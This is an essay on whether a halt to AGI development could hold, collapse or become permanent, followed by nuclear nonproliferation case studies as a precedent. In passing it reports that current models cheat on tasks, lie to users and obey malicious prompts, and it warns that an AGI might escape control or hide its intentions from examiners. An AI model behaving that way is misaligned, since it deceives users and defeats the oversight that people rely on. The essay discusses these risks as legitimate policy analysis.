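Few people expect a halt to last as long as the most time-consuming plans require. The AI Futures Project considered a full stop, which it calls Plan S, but preferred a slowdown that lets some development continue. *A short summary of AI 2040* (2026) quotes the group as saying that treaties do not last forever and that the START agreements, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, fell apart after thirty years. The group thinks even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" and lead to another dangerous race.

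Carlsmith shows how quickly a halt could weaken if governments controlled only the chips. At recent rates, better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore need a little over two years to catch up with a leader who had stopped, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a halt, since there would be fewer researchers and less compute for experiments. He thinks a halt of a few years is feasible but doubts that one could last for decades.

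A halt may also become more dangerous to end. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by the research group Forethought in July 2026, Tom Davidson considers a deal that restrains AI software while the world keeps building chips, as the AI Futures Project proposes. On the project's figures, the world's compute grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. Davidson would rather freeze the hardware first and let software improve slowly. Even then, untried methods could accumulate during a strict halt, and the first country to leave it could use them.

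The opposite danger is that a halt continues after it should end. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), sees a considerable chance that a pause would become a ban with no end date, because it is unclear whether societies will ever lift some of their existing bans. Yudkowsky similarly worried in 2021 that if campaigners frightened the public enough to stop every AI project, they might also stop the one project that could use a breakthrough in alignment. A participant replied that this was possible but far from certain.

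Officials would have the same incentive to keep waiting as the vaccine regulators that AI Impacts studied. A plan for ending the halt would help counter that incentive if it set out in advance what evidence officials should act on. It would do less to keep the halt from collapsing, because a country that no longer fears AI, or fears its rivals more, can leave before the work is finished.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

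The time gained from a halt is much less useful if researchers cannot learn how to align a superintelligence without first building something close to one. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and wants any halt to allow alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. A halt that banned this research too might last several years and leave researchers little better prepared when it broke down.

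Scher and colleagues doubt that stronger systems would help much with alignment. An early AGI might not be capable enough to solve it quickly, and a more capable one would be more likely to escape control. Developers would also need to trust the AGI, or get honest work from it without trusting it, before alignment was solved. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people cannot check whether an alignment plan written by an AI is safe. These arguments count against relying on stronger models, but they are not evidence that human researchers could do the work without them.

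The dispute may not matter much in the first years of a halt. Scher and colleagues point out that developers cannot reliably stop current models from cheating on tasks, lying to users or obeying malicious prompts, so much work remains on existing systems. By April 2026 Yudkowsky regarded Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a potential danger on the scale of a hostile state, because it could find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser. Researchers who had to stop at that level would still have highly capable models to study. The MIRI draft would also let people keep using existing models, some of which could help with safety research, although the draft's limits on AI research might also restrict some of that work.

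It is harder to say what would happen after those problems were solved. Tom Reed's summary of an August 2026 podcast interview describes a research programme called Resolution, which starts from the view that experiments on the best current models can approach superintelligence only "from below". The programme will add mathematical theory and scaled-down experiments meant to reproduce the problems that appear above human level. If this works, researchers could keep making progress during a long halt without stronger models. Otherwise, each extra year will probably teach them less than the one before, and they will have to choose between building stronger models and waiting for smarter people.

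### Who could declare the halt over

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their restrictions: alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, experts should agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments should have strong controls on misuse and proliferation. Tens of thousands of people signed a public statement from late 2025 calling for broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence.

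Expert agreement is weaker evidence than a track record, which an outsider could check. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans are not intelligent enough to reliably tell whether they have solved alignment. If they are right, a consensus among today's researchers should not end the halt, which would have to last at least until there are much smarter researchers. That might, for example, extend a ten-year halt to forty years.

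Carlsmith objects to very high standards, such as formal proof, for a different reason. Waiting leaves the world exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might reduce. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from such causes at roughly 0.1 percent a year. On a simple model, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.1 percentage points. That threshold rises to somewhat under one point if the aim is to keep people now alive from dying before superintelligence arrives. He thinks research could easily achieve such reductions for years, though perhaps not for decades.

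The two approaches would lead to different decisions if safety research stalled. Suppose that after 15 years researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and had no idea how to lower it further. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 percent chance of extinction as unacceptable, and would presumably keep the halt in place. On Carlsmith's model, there would be little to gain by waiting if somebody was going to build superintelligence eventually, and he thinks somebody will, because any halt will be imperfect. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If leaders abandoned it for that reason, the halt would end because it was failing, whether or not the conditions for lifting it had been met.

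Even if researchers met the condition for ending a halt, this might be hard to certify. A developer seeking permission to continue would have to show inspectors why its system was safe, which could mean revealing its most valuable methods. Carlsmith thinks a national regulator could keep such secrets. An international body with both American and Chinese staff would have much more trouble convincing either country that nothing would leak. He suggests replacing the single decision to end a halt with a series of smaller ones. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, and regulators would adjust the standards as they learned. This would make the halt less likely to become permanent by default, but it would also give impatient governments many more chances to argue that a standard is too strict.

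A stated condition for lifting a halt makes it different from indefinite suppression only if achievable evidence could satisfy the condition and the parties trust someone to judge that evidence. The MIRI draft partly meets the first requirement but leaves the details open. If either is missing, the main difference is that people keep looking for a way to end the halt. That work still has some value because they might find one, but the halt would have to be as durable as one that nobody ever intended to lift.

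## The view that suppression would fail or cost too much

Some opponents of a halt doubt that it could last indefinitely, while others fear that it could. The AI researcher Nora Belrose holds both positions, and in *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) calls her opposition "disjunctive". She thinks that the world is unlikely ever to set up a global pause that does what its supporters want, and that if it did, the global government needed to enforce the pause would make permanent tyranny too likely.

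### If something can be done, somebody will do it

The most general reason to expect suppression to fail is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

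Bostrom accepts that funding and politics affect which capabilities come first. But he argues that a neglected capability will still arrive, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. If governments stopped AI research for a century while neuroscience, mathematics and electronics continued, a small group might then be able to build what would once have taken a large company years.

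Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone to develop, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though science continued. Successful indefinite suppression of AGI would be an example of the second, so opponents cannot use the conjecture to prove that suppression is impossible, because accepting it means assuming that no such attempt succeeds. The conjecture also sets no deadline, so AGI arriving after a 500-year ban would be consistent with it. Bostrom adds that people might obtain a capability and never use it.

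In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, grants that the conjecture is false if read strictly. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, and any civilization has finite time and materials, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He finds this objection uninteresting. He cares more about whether a civilization can get any significant capability that somebody in it wants, even if only one person wants it.

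Some possible technologies might end the world, and Sandberg thinks this is a good reason for people to coordinate to make the conjecture false. But he surveys past attempts and concludes that none of the bans "have been watertight". Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, few people want it, and a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions. By these criteria, AGI is a poor candidate for a ban. Training the largest systems takes enormous data centers, but many companies and governments want the result, and no single authority governs them all.

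One of his observations supports the view that suppression could work: bans reduce research on a technology more than they reduce its use. After decades of drug prohibition, production and use are still widespread, but scientific research on the drugs has fallen drastically, because scientists depend on legal employers and public funding while smugglers already work outside the law. A ban on AGI research would mostly affect scientists and would probably stop most of them. That is enough to keep a field small, but perhaps not enough to prevent an invention that only one group has to make.

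### Rival states and companies

The conjecture concerns the very long run, but competition could end a halt within a few years. Belrose argues that every country would gain enormous economic and military benefits by refusing to sign a treaty, or by signing it and continuing in secret. Supporters of a pause reply that stopping is in every country's interest, but they would have to persuade every government that alignment is as hard as they think. Belrose doesn't accept the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, because AGI would be far more useful than those weapons. She expects something more like the race for the atomic bomb.

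Matthew Barnett compares AI with tax havens. Governments share an interest in taxing capital and have tried several times to eliminate the havens. The havens survive because a country that cuts its rates attracts money from the rest. He expects the reward for building AGI to be much larger than the reward for being a tax haven.

Companies have the same problem on a shorter timescale. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers a leading developer that pauses on its own to take extra precautions. Its pause lasts until a competitor catches up, and he notes that the current leader is only a few months ahead.

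Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, goes further in a blog post, "The future of AI is already written". Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, paraphrases its message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them". Drago rejects this determinism and thinks people can still influence which technologies come first. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting as a single agent. He writes that an "intentional civilization" could steer its technological development. The fictional world of dath ilan is an example of one. Kulveit concedes that humanity is not very coordinated now, so his reply shows only that the future is open.

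Grace's games offer the better answer to the competition argument. A tax haven gets richer at its neighbors' expense, but a country that builds a misaligned AGI is destroyed along with them. The comparison therefore holds only for governments that expect to survive, and they could change their minds, though it is unclear whether they will do so in time. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that nobody should be building superintelligence, but is not optimistic that the world will give up the promised wealth without proof that the danger is real and close. It notes that the United States could not even stop the sale of its own valuable chips to China.

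### A pause that half works

A partly effective pause might also do harm. Belrose thinks governments would probably adopt a weaker pause than campaigners want, one that left out some countries and did not cover chips. She expects illegal laboratories to train their systems on hardware abroad and the least cautious researchers to work for countries that had not paused. She also expects those countries to invest more in the hope of getting ahead.

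She also thinks safety research would suffer without stronger systems to test ideas on. As evidence, she cites the years before the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they mostly produced theory and philosophical argument, and she thinks little of it was useful.

Her third worry is a hardware overhang, the same build-up of chips during a pause that Davidson warns about. Between 2006 and 2021, hardware performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, it would be 16 times higher after a ten-year pause and 256 times higher after a twenty-year pause. Developers could then make a sudden leap in capability, with little time to notice and fix problems. Belrose believes that almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such leaps.

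The overhang is a serious objection to any pause that does not restrict chipmaking. It is weaker against Davidson's proposal to freeze the hardware first, although Belrose would say that politicians are less likely to agree to that. Her argument about safety research is out of date. She assumed that a pause would confine researchers to systems no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align "pretty well". Today's systems are much stronger and still have plenty of unsolved problems. Her comparison with the years before 2020 would apply again only if a halt lasted until researchers ran out of such problems.

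Belrose puts the burden of proof on campaigners because societies do not pause most new technologies. A LessWrong commenter replied that most new technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the main issue is whether other countries would join. Another reader, commenting on *AI pause will likely backfire* on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested a national pause as a stopgap until there was international regulation. Belrose replied that supporters of a stopgap cannot assume the regulation will follow, and must ask whether the pause would be worse than nothing if it didn't. That demand is fair, but her own list of harms also consists of predictions, and she gives no probabilities for them. She partly admits this weakness when she says that some of them are likely to be wrong.

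### The lives and wealth forgone

If a ban did hold, it would rule out an aligned superintelligence, which might prevent most of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day. Bostrom therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

He takes the average person alive today to have 40 years left. He supposes that medicine developed by a superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching a superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if

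(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. Much of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then allows for a delay during which research makes the launch safer, since few people propose to choose between now and never. By his formula, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is a little over nine years. If it starts at 20 percent, the best delay is about eight months, and if it starts at 5 percent, there should be no delay. In the first two cases, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Scher and colleagues would wait longer, because they reject even a 10 percent risk.

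His more complex models allow for people who dislike risking their lives or care less about the distant future. In these models, long delays remain best only when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow but not too slow. He suggests reaching AGI quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers will learn fastest when they can study the real system.

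All of this counts only people alive now. In 2003, counting future generations as well, Bostrom concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not argue that the narrower view is correct, only that it may be one component of a better view. A critic there expects people to quote the paper as general support for going faster anyway. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for acceleration, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

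The calculation also depends on how much medicine improves in the meantime. Bostrom points out that if people became confident that doctors would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would carry no more risk of death for them than a wait of less than ten years does now. If a ban left biomedical research alone, the risk of death from each additional year of waiting might therefore fall over time.

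The same is true of wealth, to a lesser degree. Barnett cites economic models in which AI makes people several orders of magnitude richer. Heninger, who studied the American nuclear industry for AI Impacts, expects the median person to be much wealthier in a hundred years even without AGI. Both could be right, in which case people under a ban would become much wealthier than people are today, but far less wealthy than they would have been without the ban.

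### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

The highest Keeper asked dath ilan's politicians to accept mass surveillance. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why a real society might face the same choice. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which have mixed effects or do moderate harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

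The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

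Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A dath ilani Szilard could go to the Keepers, but on Earth he could persuade other physicists to keep quiet only by telling them why, which would spread the secret. If President Roosevelt banned nuclear physics without giving a reason, some of the expelled graduate students would guess it correctly. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, reward informers and raid private homes.

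Bostrom concludes that a general defense against "black balls", his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would take real-time surveillance of the whole world and much stronger global governance. He leaves open whether such technologies are possible, but thinks nobody should be confident that they aren't. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

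Barnett applies the argument to AI. He estimates from the brain's computing power that developers should eventually be able to train a human-level system with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. If an international ban made chips ten times as expensive, continued progress in hardware could cancel the increase within about a decade. Better methods often come from small experiments and papers shared online, so stopping progress in methods as well would mean policing what people publish. He concludes, with some uncertainty, that a halt of more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. As an example of what that might involve, he quotes Bostrom's description of a "freedom tag", a device that everyone must wear around the neck and that streams video and sound to monitoring stations.

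Heninger cites nuclear power and also answers that progress in AI methods would slow dramatically once money and talent had moved elsewhere. Readers also told Barnett that people would give up a pause long before they accepted totalitarian rule. If so, the ban would collapse at the point where it needed a police state, and liberty would be fairly safe.

The harm done by suppression would depend largely on how narrowly governments could target their controls. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Controls on advanced chips would be similarly narrow, and much less intrusive than watching every programmer, as long as AGI developers needed those chips. But even narrow controls can concentrate power. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work into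 the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk that someone would use AI to stage a coup.

Barnett agrees that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, but he opposes an indefinite ban because he thinks the evidence for such a catastrophe is weak. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence, and that developers have made each generation of models more controllable by finding and fixing problems. Critics reply that some dangerous behavior would not appear until systems were very capable, so its absence in weaker ones is not reassuring. This disagreement matters more than any dispute about the drawbacks of a ban, because almost nobody would object to strict controls on something certain to kill everyone.

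### The regulatory ratchet

A long halt could begin without a police state. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose legal restrictions that have no fixed end and delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Lawmakers could impose them openly or extend a temporary measure, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a plan to close every plant. Regulators could also tighten the rules until nobody found it worthwhile to build, as they did with American reactors. Heninger finds the American case comforting, but Barnett sees it as a warning that a ban can happen without anyone deciding on one.

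He expects AI to be especially prone to this because nobody can prove that a system is safe. Many people's main fear is that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubts that developers could meet a standard of proof within decades, or perhaps even centuries. Because of the overhang, a longer pause also means a bigger leap when it ends, which gives regulators who see it coming a good reason to extend the pause again.

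Bostrom describes another way a delay could continue indefinitely. The people who control a launch might keep putting it off while still intending to go ahead, like a swimmer who dreads getting into cold water, particularly if they are always fairly young and healthy and so have decades to spare. By the time those decades have passed, others will have replaced them and will have their own reasons to wait.

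Opponents of a ban consider permanent stagnation itself a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of most of what the future could have contained, even if nobody dies, and a world that never built superintelligence might suffer that loss. Barnett imagines a world government so stable that after some centuries its citizens see technological standstill as natural, until a war, a plague or some other shock destroys them. He doesn't consider this particularly plausible.

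Heninger would reply that a ban on AGI is not a ban on progress. This is convincing for a fifty-year ban but less so for a much longer one, because progress in other fields keeps making AGI easier to build. If the completion conjecture is true, only an end to scientific and technological development in general could prevent AGI forever, and that is the stagnation that opponents of a ban fear. Permanent suppression would therefore mean losing far more than AGI unless the conjecture is false.

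### Too weak to hold or too strong to lift

The two cases against suppression conflict. If people can evade every ban, there is little reason to worry about a permanent one, and if regulation keeps tightening on its own, competition cannot be as irresistible as Mechanize thinks. In 2023 Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, gave substantial odds to a long legal ban on something his company now describes as inevitable.

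Belrose holds both worries, which is consistent for someone unsure which way a ban would fail. Bostrom clarifies the trade-off by comparing kinds of pause. If one company pauses and gives up its lead, the pause is unlikely to become permanent because rivals will end it. A tightly enforced global ban could become permanent because development could not continue anywhere. With looser enforcement, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative states. A ban could also fail in both ways, by stopping careful developers for decades while a careless one carried on in secret.

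But the two objections can't simply be added together, because a ban that collapses after 30 years would not cause permanent stagnation. Such a ban might also satisfy people who only want time for alignment research.

### Where the three views part

There is disagreement about what history shows among people who think restraint is achievable, those who think it can only delay AGI and those who oppose it. Grace sees many tempting technologies that societies left alone, while Sandberg sees bans that some people always evaded. Those who want a delay need only believe that a ban can hold for a few decades.

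They also disagree about whether advanced chips are scarce enough for governments to control AGI research through them. If they are, a halt might require inspectors in a few hundred buildings. But if better methods eventually let people build AGI on ordinary computers, Barnett's argument about surveillance becomes much harder to answer.

Belrose fears that a country might sign a treaty and continue AGI research in secret. Some cheating is almost certain in any agreement that lasts for decades, but it would defeat suppression only if a secret project could reach AGI before anyone found and stopped it.

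Finally, they disagree about whether institutions can last. A ban meant to hold for centuries would need each generation of officials to keep enforcing it and still be able to recognize a good reason to end it.

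## Nuclear weapons and the states that gave them up

People on both sides of the argument about AGI use nuclear weapons as a precedent. Yudkowsky cites their slow spread as evidence that countries can hold back a technology without a world dictatorship, while Belrose expects AGI to set off a race like the one that produced the bomb. In the 1960s forecasters expected dozens of nuclear-armed states, but today there are nine. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite calls these forecasts "nightmare proliferation scenarios" and asks why they failed.

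### How many states tried

According to *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017), at least 31 countries have explored building nuclear weapons since the late 1930s. Seventeen of them launched weapons programmes, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, which leaves the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as the nine nuclear-armed states.

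These figures depend on the definitions in Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), whose dataset is based on Bleek's. A country is considering nuclear weapons if its leaders explore whether to acquire them, or build up relevant abilities without a dedicated programme. It is pursuing them if it has an active programme to get weapons, or to be able to make them on short notice. It possesses them if it has a nuclear explosive that it can deliver. A test is neither necessary nor sufficient for possession. India exploded a device in 1974, years before it had a weapon it could deliver. Israel has never acknowledged a test, but Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear* notes that most observers have regarded it as nuclear-armed since the 1960s.

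Researchers classify nuclear weapons activity differently. Jo and Gartzke's *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”* (2006) uses only two stages, a production programme and possession, so it has no separate category for governments that only explored the option. Even summaries of Bleek's paper disagree, and another one gives its number of programmes as 16. Maas's range of 31 to 38 programmes considered or begun shows how much the count depends on judgment. Governments hide weapons work, and much of it looks the same as work on nuclear power.

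Of the 31 countries that at least explored building nuclear weapons, 22 have none today, and 14 of those stopped before seriously trying to build one. Of the 17 that launched a programme, ten (59 percent) succeeded. This success rate is more relevant to AGI than the overall record of restraint, because several companies are already trying to build AGI.

### Scarce material and a treaty

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and weapon designers usually want about 90 percent. Enriching uranium to that level takes a plant full of centrifuges or another large installation. Plutonium is produced in a reactor, and separating it from the spent fuel takes a reprocessing plant. The principles of a simple bomb have been public for decades, but governments can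 still control the technology by restricting access to these scarce materials.

In the mid-1970s the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), a discussion among historians and political scientists, describes research on how the United States and the Soviet Union "colluded" to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They did so while aiming thousands of warheads at each other, which is an encouraging precedent for cooperation between the United States and China on AI.

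The choke point has become less effective, however. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics, 2021) cites the physicist R. Scott Kemp's argument that equipment that was exotic half a century ago is "now pedestrian", so a determined government can often buy or make it.

The legal framework is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which states began signing in 1968. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Knox and Squassoni (2021) count 57 members at the end of 1970 and 191 today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

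The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. More than 180 countries have therefore renounced nuclear weapons indefinitely, which is about as close as the world has come to suppressing a powerful technology forever. However, any member can withdraw on three months' notice.

Inspections worked poorly at first against secret sites, because inspectors mostly checked material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member in good standing, had been running a large secret programme. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it.

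### Why some programmes ended

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It enriched uranium by a process it had developed itself, and by the end of the 1980s it had six bombs. The government planned to reveal them if Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa threatened the country, hoping to force Western powers to step in. By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was fading. F. W. de Klerk, who became president that year, wanted to end South Africa's isolation and was preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid. He ordered the bombs dismantled and took the country into the NPT in 1991. He told the public about the bombs only in 1993. Some historians suspect that the white government also didn't want to leave the weapons to its successor.

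De Klerk could act quickly because the arsenal was small and secret. The public had not grown attached to it, and few officials' careers depended on it. None of the nine remaining nuclear states is in that position. Scholars have only one clear case to study, and *A theory of nuclear disarmament* notes that they have put surprisingly little effort into explaining what might lead an armed state to disarm.

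Sweden stopped much earlier. It had uranium and capable engineers, and it faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic. Its defense researchers began work on nuclear weapons in 1945. By the late 1950s senior officers wanted a bomb, but the governing Social Democrats were split, with the party's women's federation leading the opposition. Prime Minister Tage Erlander put off the decision. Researchers could continue work described as protection against nuclear attack, some of which would also have helped them build a weapon. Meanwhile the cost became clearer, and the armed forces saw that a bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional arms. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and wound down the work. It was officially neutral, but many of its planners assumed the United States would help if the Soviet Union attacked.

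The United States threatened South Korea, whereas no protector had to threaten Sweden. President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after Washington withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. He arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but cancelled the purchase in 1976 after American officials warned that it would endanger the whole alliance. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw the remaining American ground troops, which risked prompting South Korea to seek nuclear weapons again. *Atomic Assurance*, a book on alliances and nuclear weapons, opens with a meeting in the middle of that year at which the American ambassador asked how to keep South Korea from working on nuclear weapons. A South Korean nuclear scientist suggested that the United States extend its nuclear protection.

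The United States had to stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme twice. Taiwan began the programme after China's first test in 1964 and gave up work on reprocessing under American pressure in the 1970s, but resumed in secret in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its research reactor and dismantle its plant for separating plutonium. Washington could insist because Taiwan depended on the United States for weapons, reactor fuel and defence against China. Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* compares Taiwan with Pakistan, Iran and France to work out when American pressure succeeds. France and Pakistan both built the bomb despite being allies of the United States.

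Argentina and Brazil restrained each other. Under military governments, both developed enrichment technology outside international inspection, although historians disagree about how firmly either had decided to build a bomb. After civilians returned to power in the 1980s, the two presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test. The following year the countries set up a joint agency, in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. They joined the NPT only later, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Both kept their enrichment technology, so each could start again, but the other would probably notice.

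Libya gave up its programme as part of a bargain. Muammar Gaddafi had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but his engineers were far from making a weapon. Libya was also under American sanctions. Gaddafi opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, just before they invaded Iraq. In October the American, British, German and Italian governments had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where they found centrifuge parts on board. In December Gaddafi renounced the programme and let the Americans take the equipment away. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year.

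In 2011 NATO aircraft supported a rebellion against Gaddafi, and rebels killed him. North Korea's government publicly concluded that he should have kept his nuclear programme. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) describes a wider pattern in which the United States has punished Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran even after they took steps to limit their programmes. A threat of sanctions is useful only if the target believes that complying will avoid or end them.

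### Inherited weapons

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan never built nuclear weapons, though they often appear in lists of countries that gave them up. They had Soviet weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Our World in Data leaves them out of its count of nuclear powers because they never had operational control of the weapons.

According to HCSS (2025), a Dutch security research center, Ukraine inherited the third largest nuclear stockpile in the world and could have developed an independent nuclear programme from it. After a heated internal debate, it agreed in 1994 to send the warheads to Russia and join the NPT. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States gave it security "assurances" in the Budapest Memorandum, and Belarus and Kazakhstan signed similar agreements. None of the three powers promised to fight for Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and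 invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

It is hard to say whether keeping the weapons would have protected Ukraine, since it would first have had to take control of them, maintain them and withstand the reactions of Russia and the United States. But any government now offered a written assurance in exchange for giving up a powerful technology will remember that Russia broke the one it gave Ukraine.

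### What predicts a reversal

Judging by these stories, almost anything can end a programme. Several researchers have studied statistically which pressures work, and they disagree most about threats.

In her 2019 book *Delaying Doomsday*, the political scientist Rupal Mehta combines data on many countries with studies of India, Iran and North Korea. According to a review of the same name in Strategic Studies Quarterly, she finds that states are most likely to give up a nuclear weapons programme when the United States offers rewards that let their leaders save face, backs the offer with sanctions, and negotiates while war remains possible. The reviewer praises the evidence but objects that Mehta records sanctions only as present or absent, so that freezing a few officials' bank accounts counts the same as cutting off an entire industry. The reviewer adds that fear of attack is one reason states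 want nuclear weapons.

Petrovics thinks fear is the main problem with coercion. A sanction or threat adds to the drawbacks of a programme, but it also leads the government to believe it has a dangerous enemy. An offer of lasting cooperation brings a benefit and makes the outside world look safer. To test this, Petrovics tracks the enrichment and reprocessing plants of states that were seeking weapons between 1945 and 2012. Closing or shrinking a plant counts as rolling back, and opening or enlarging one counts as expanding. Petrovics then compares these changes with the policies each state had faced the year before.

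States rolled back in just over 12 percent of years after a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement and in 5 percent of other years. For defense cooperation agreements, the figures were 13 and 6 percent. States under nuclear sanctions rolled back slightly less often than others, in 6 percent of years compared with 9 percent. States expanded their plants 23 percent of the time after explicit military threats and 14 percent of the time without them. Foreign aid, which is a less lasting commitment, did not make rollback more likely.

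Petrovics's 23 percent figure for threats comes from only 26 country-years in which a state faced one. That amounts to six expansions, when the usual rate would have produced about four, and chance could easily account for the difference. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government that has privately lost interest in the bomb is more likely to sign a cooperation agreement, while one that is determined to build it is more likely to attract sanctions. Petrovics looks at policies from the year before to avoid mistaking a response for a cause, but a loss of interest can precede both the agreement and the closure of a plant. Petrovics also counts any closure as a success, so Iran's freeze of 2003, which lasted two years, counts as a reversal.

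Sanctions probably do more good before a programme begins. Both Petrovics and CNAS cite evidence that the threat of sanctions has deterred countries from starting. If so, the countries that start anyway are mainly those that sanctions cannot deter, and a study of existing programmes will make sanctions look ineffective.

Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of studies, report a finding that the IAEA's technical cooperation programmes, which provide civilian nuclear help, make the spread of weapons more likely. India's history shows how civilian help can lead to weapons. The United States was India's main supplier of nuclear technology and materials from 1955 to 1965, and India tested its first device in 1974. Petrovics could still be right, because a reactor may tempt a country with no weapons programme to start one, and the offer of a reactor may still persuade another to close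 its centrifuge plant.

Mattiacci and Jones find that the ability to produce fissile material makes a state more likely to pursue and acquire weapons, but also more likely to reverse course. A capable state may feel safe stopping because it knows it could start again. Levite calls this hedging. Mattiacci and Jones also find that international nonproliferation rules make states that already have programmes less likely to give them up. One possible reason is that the rules deter less committed states from starting, so the states that do start are mostly determined ones.

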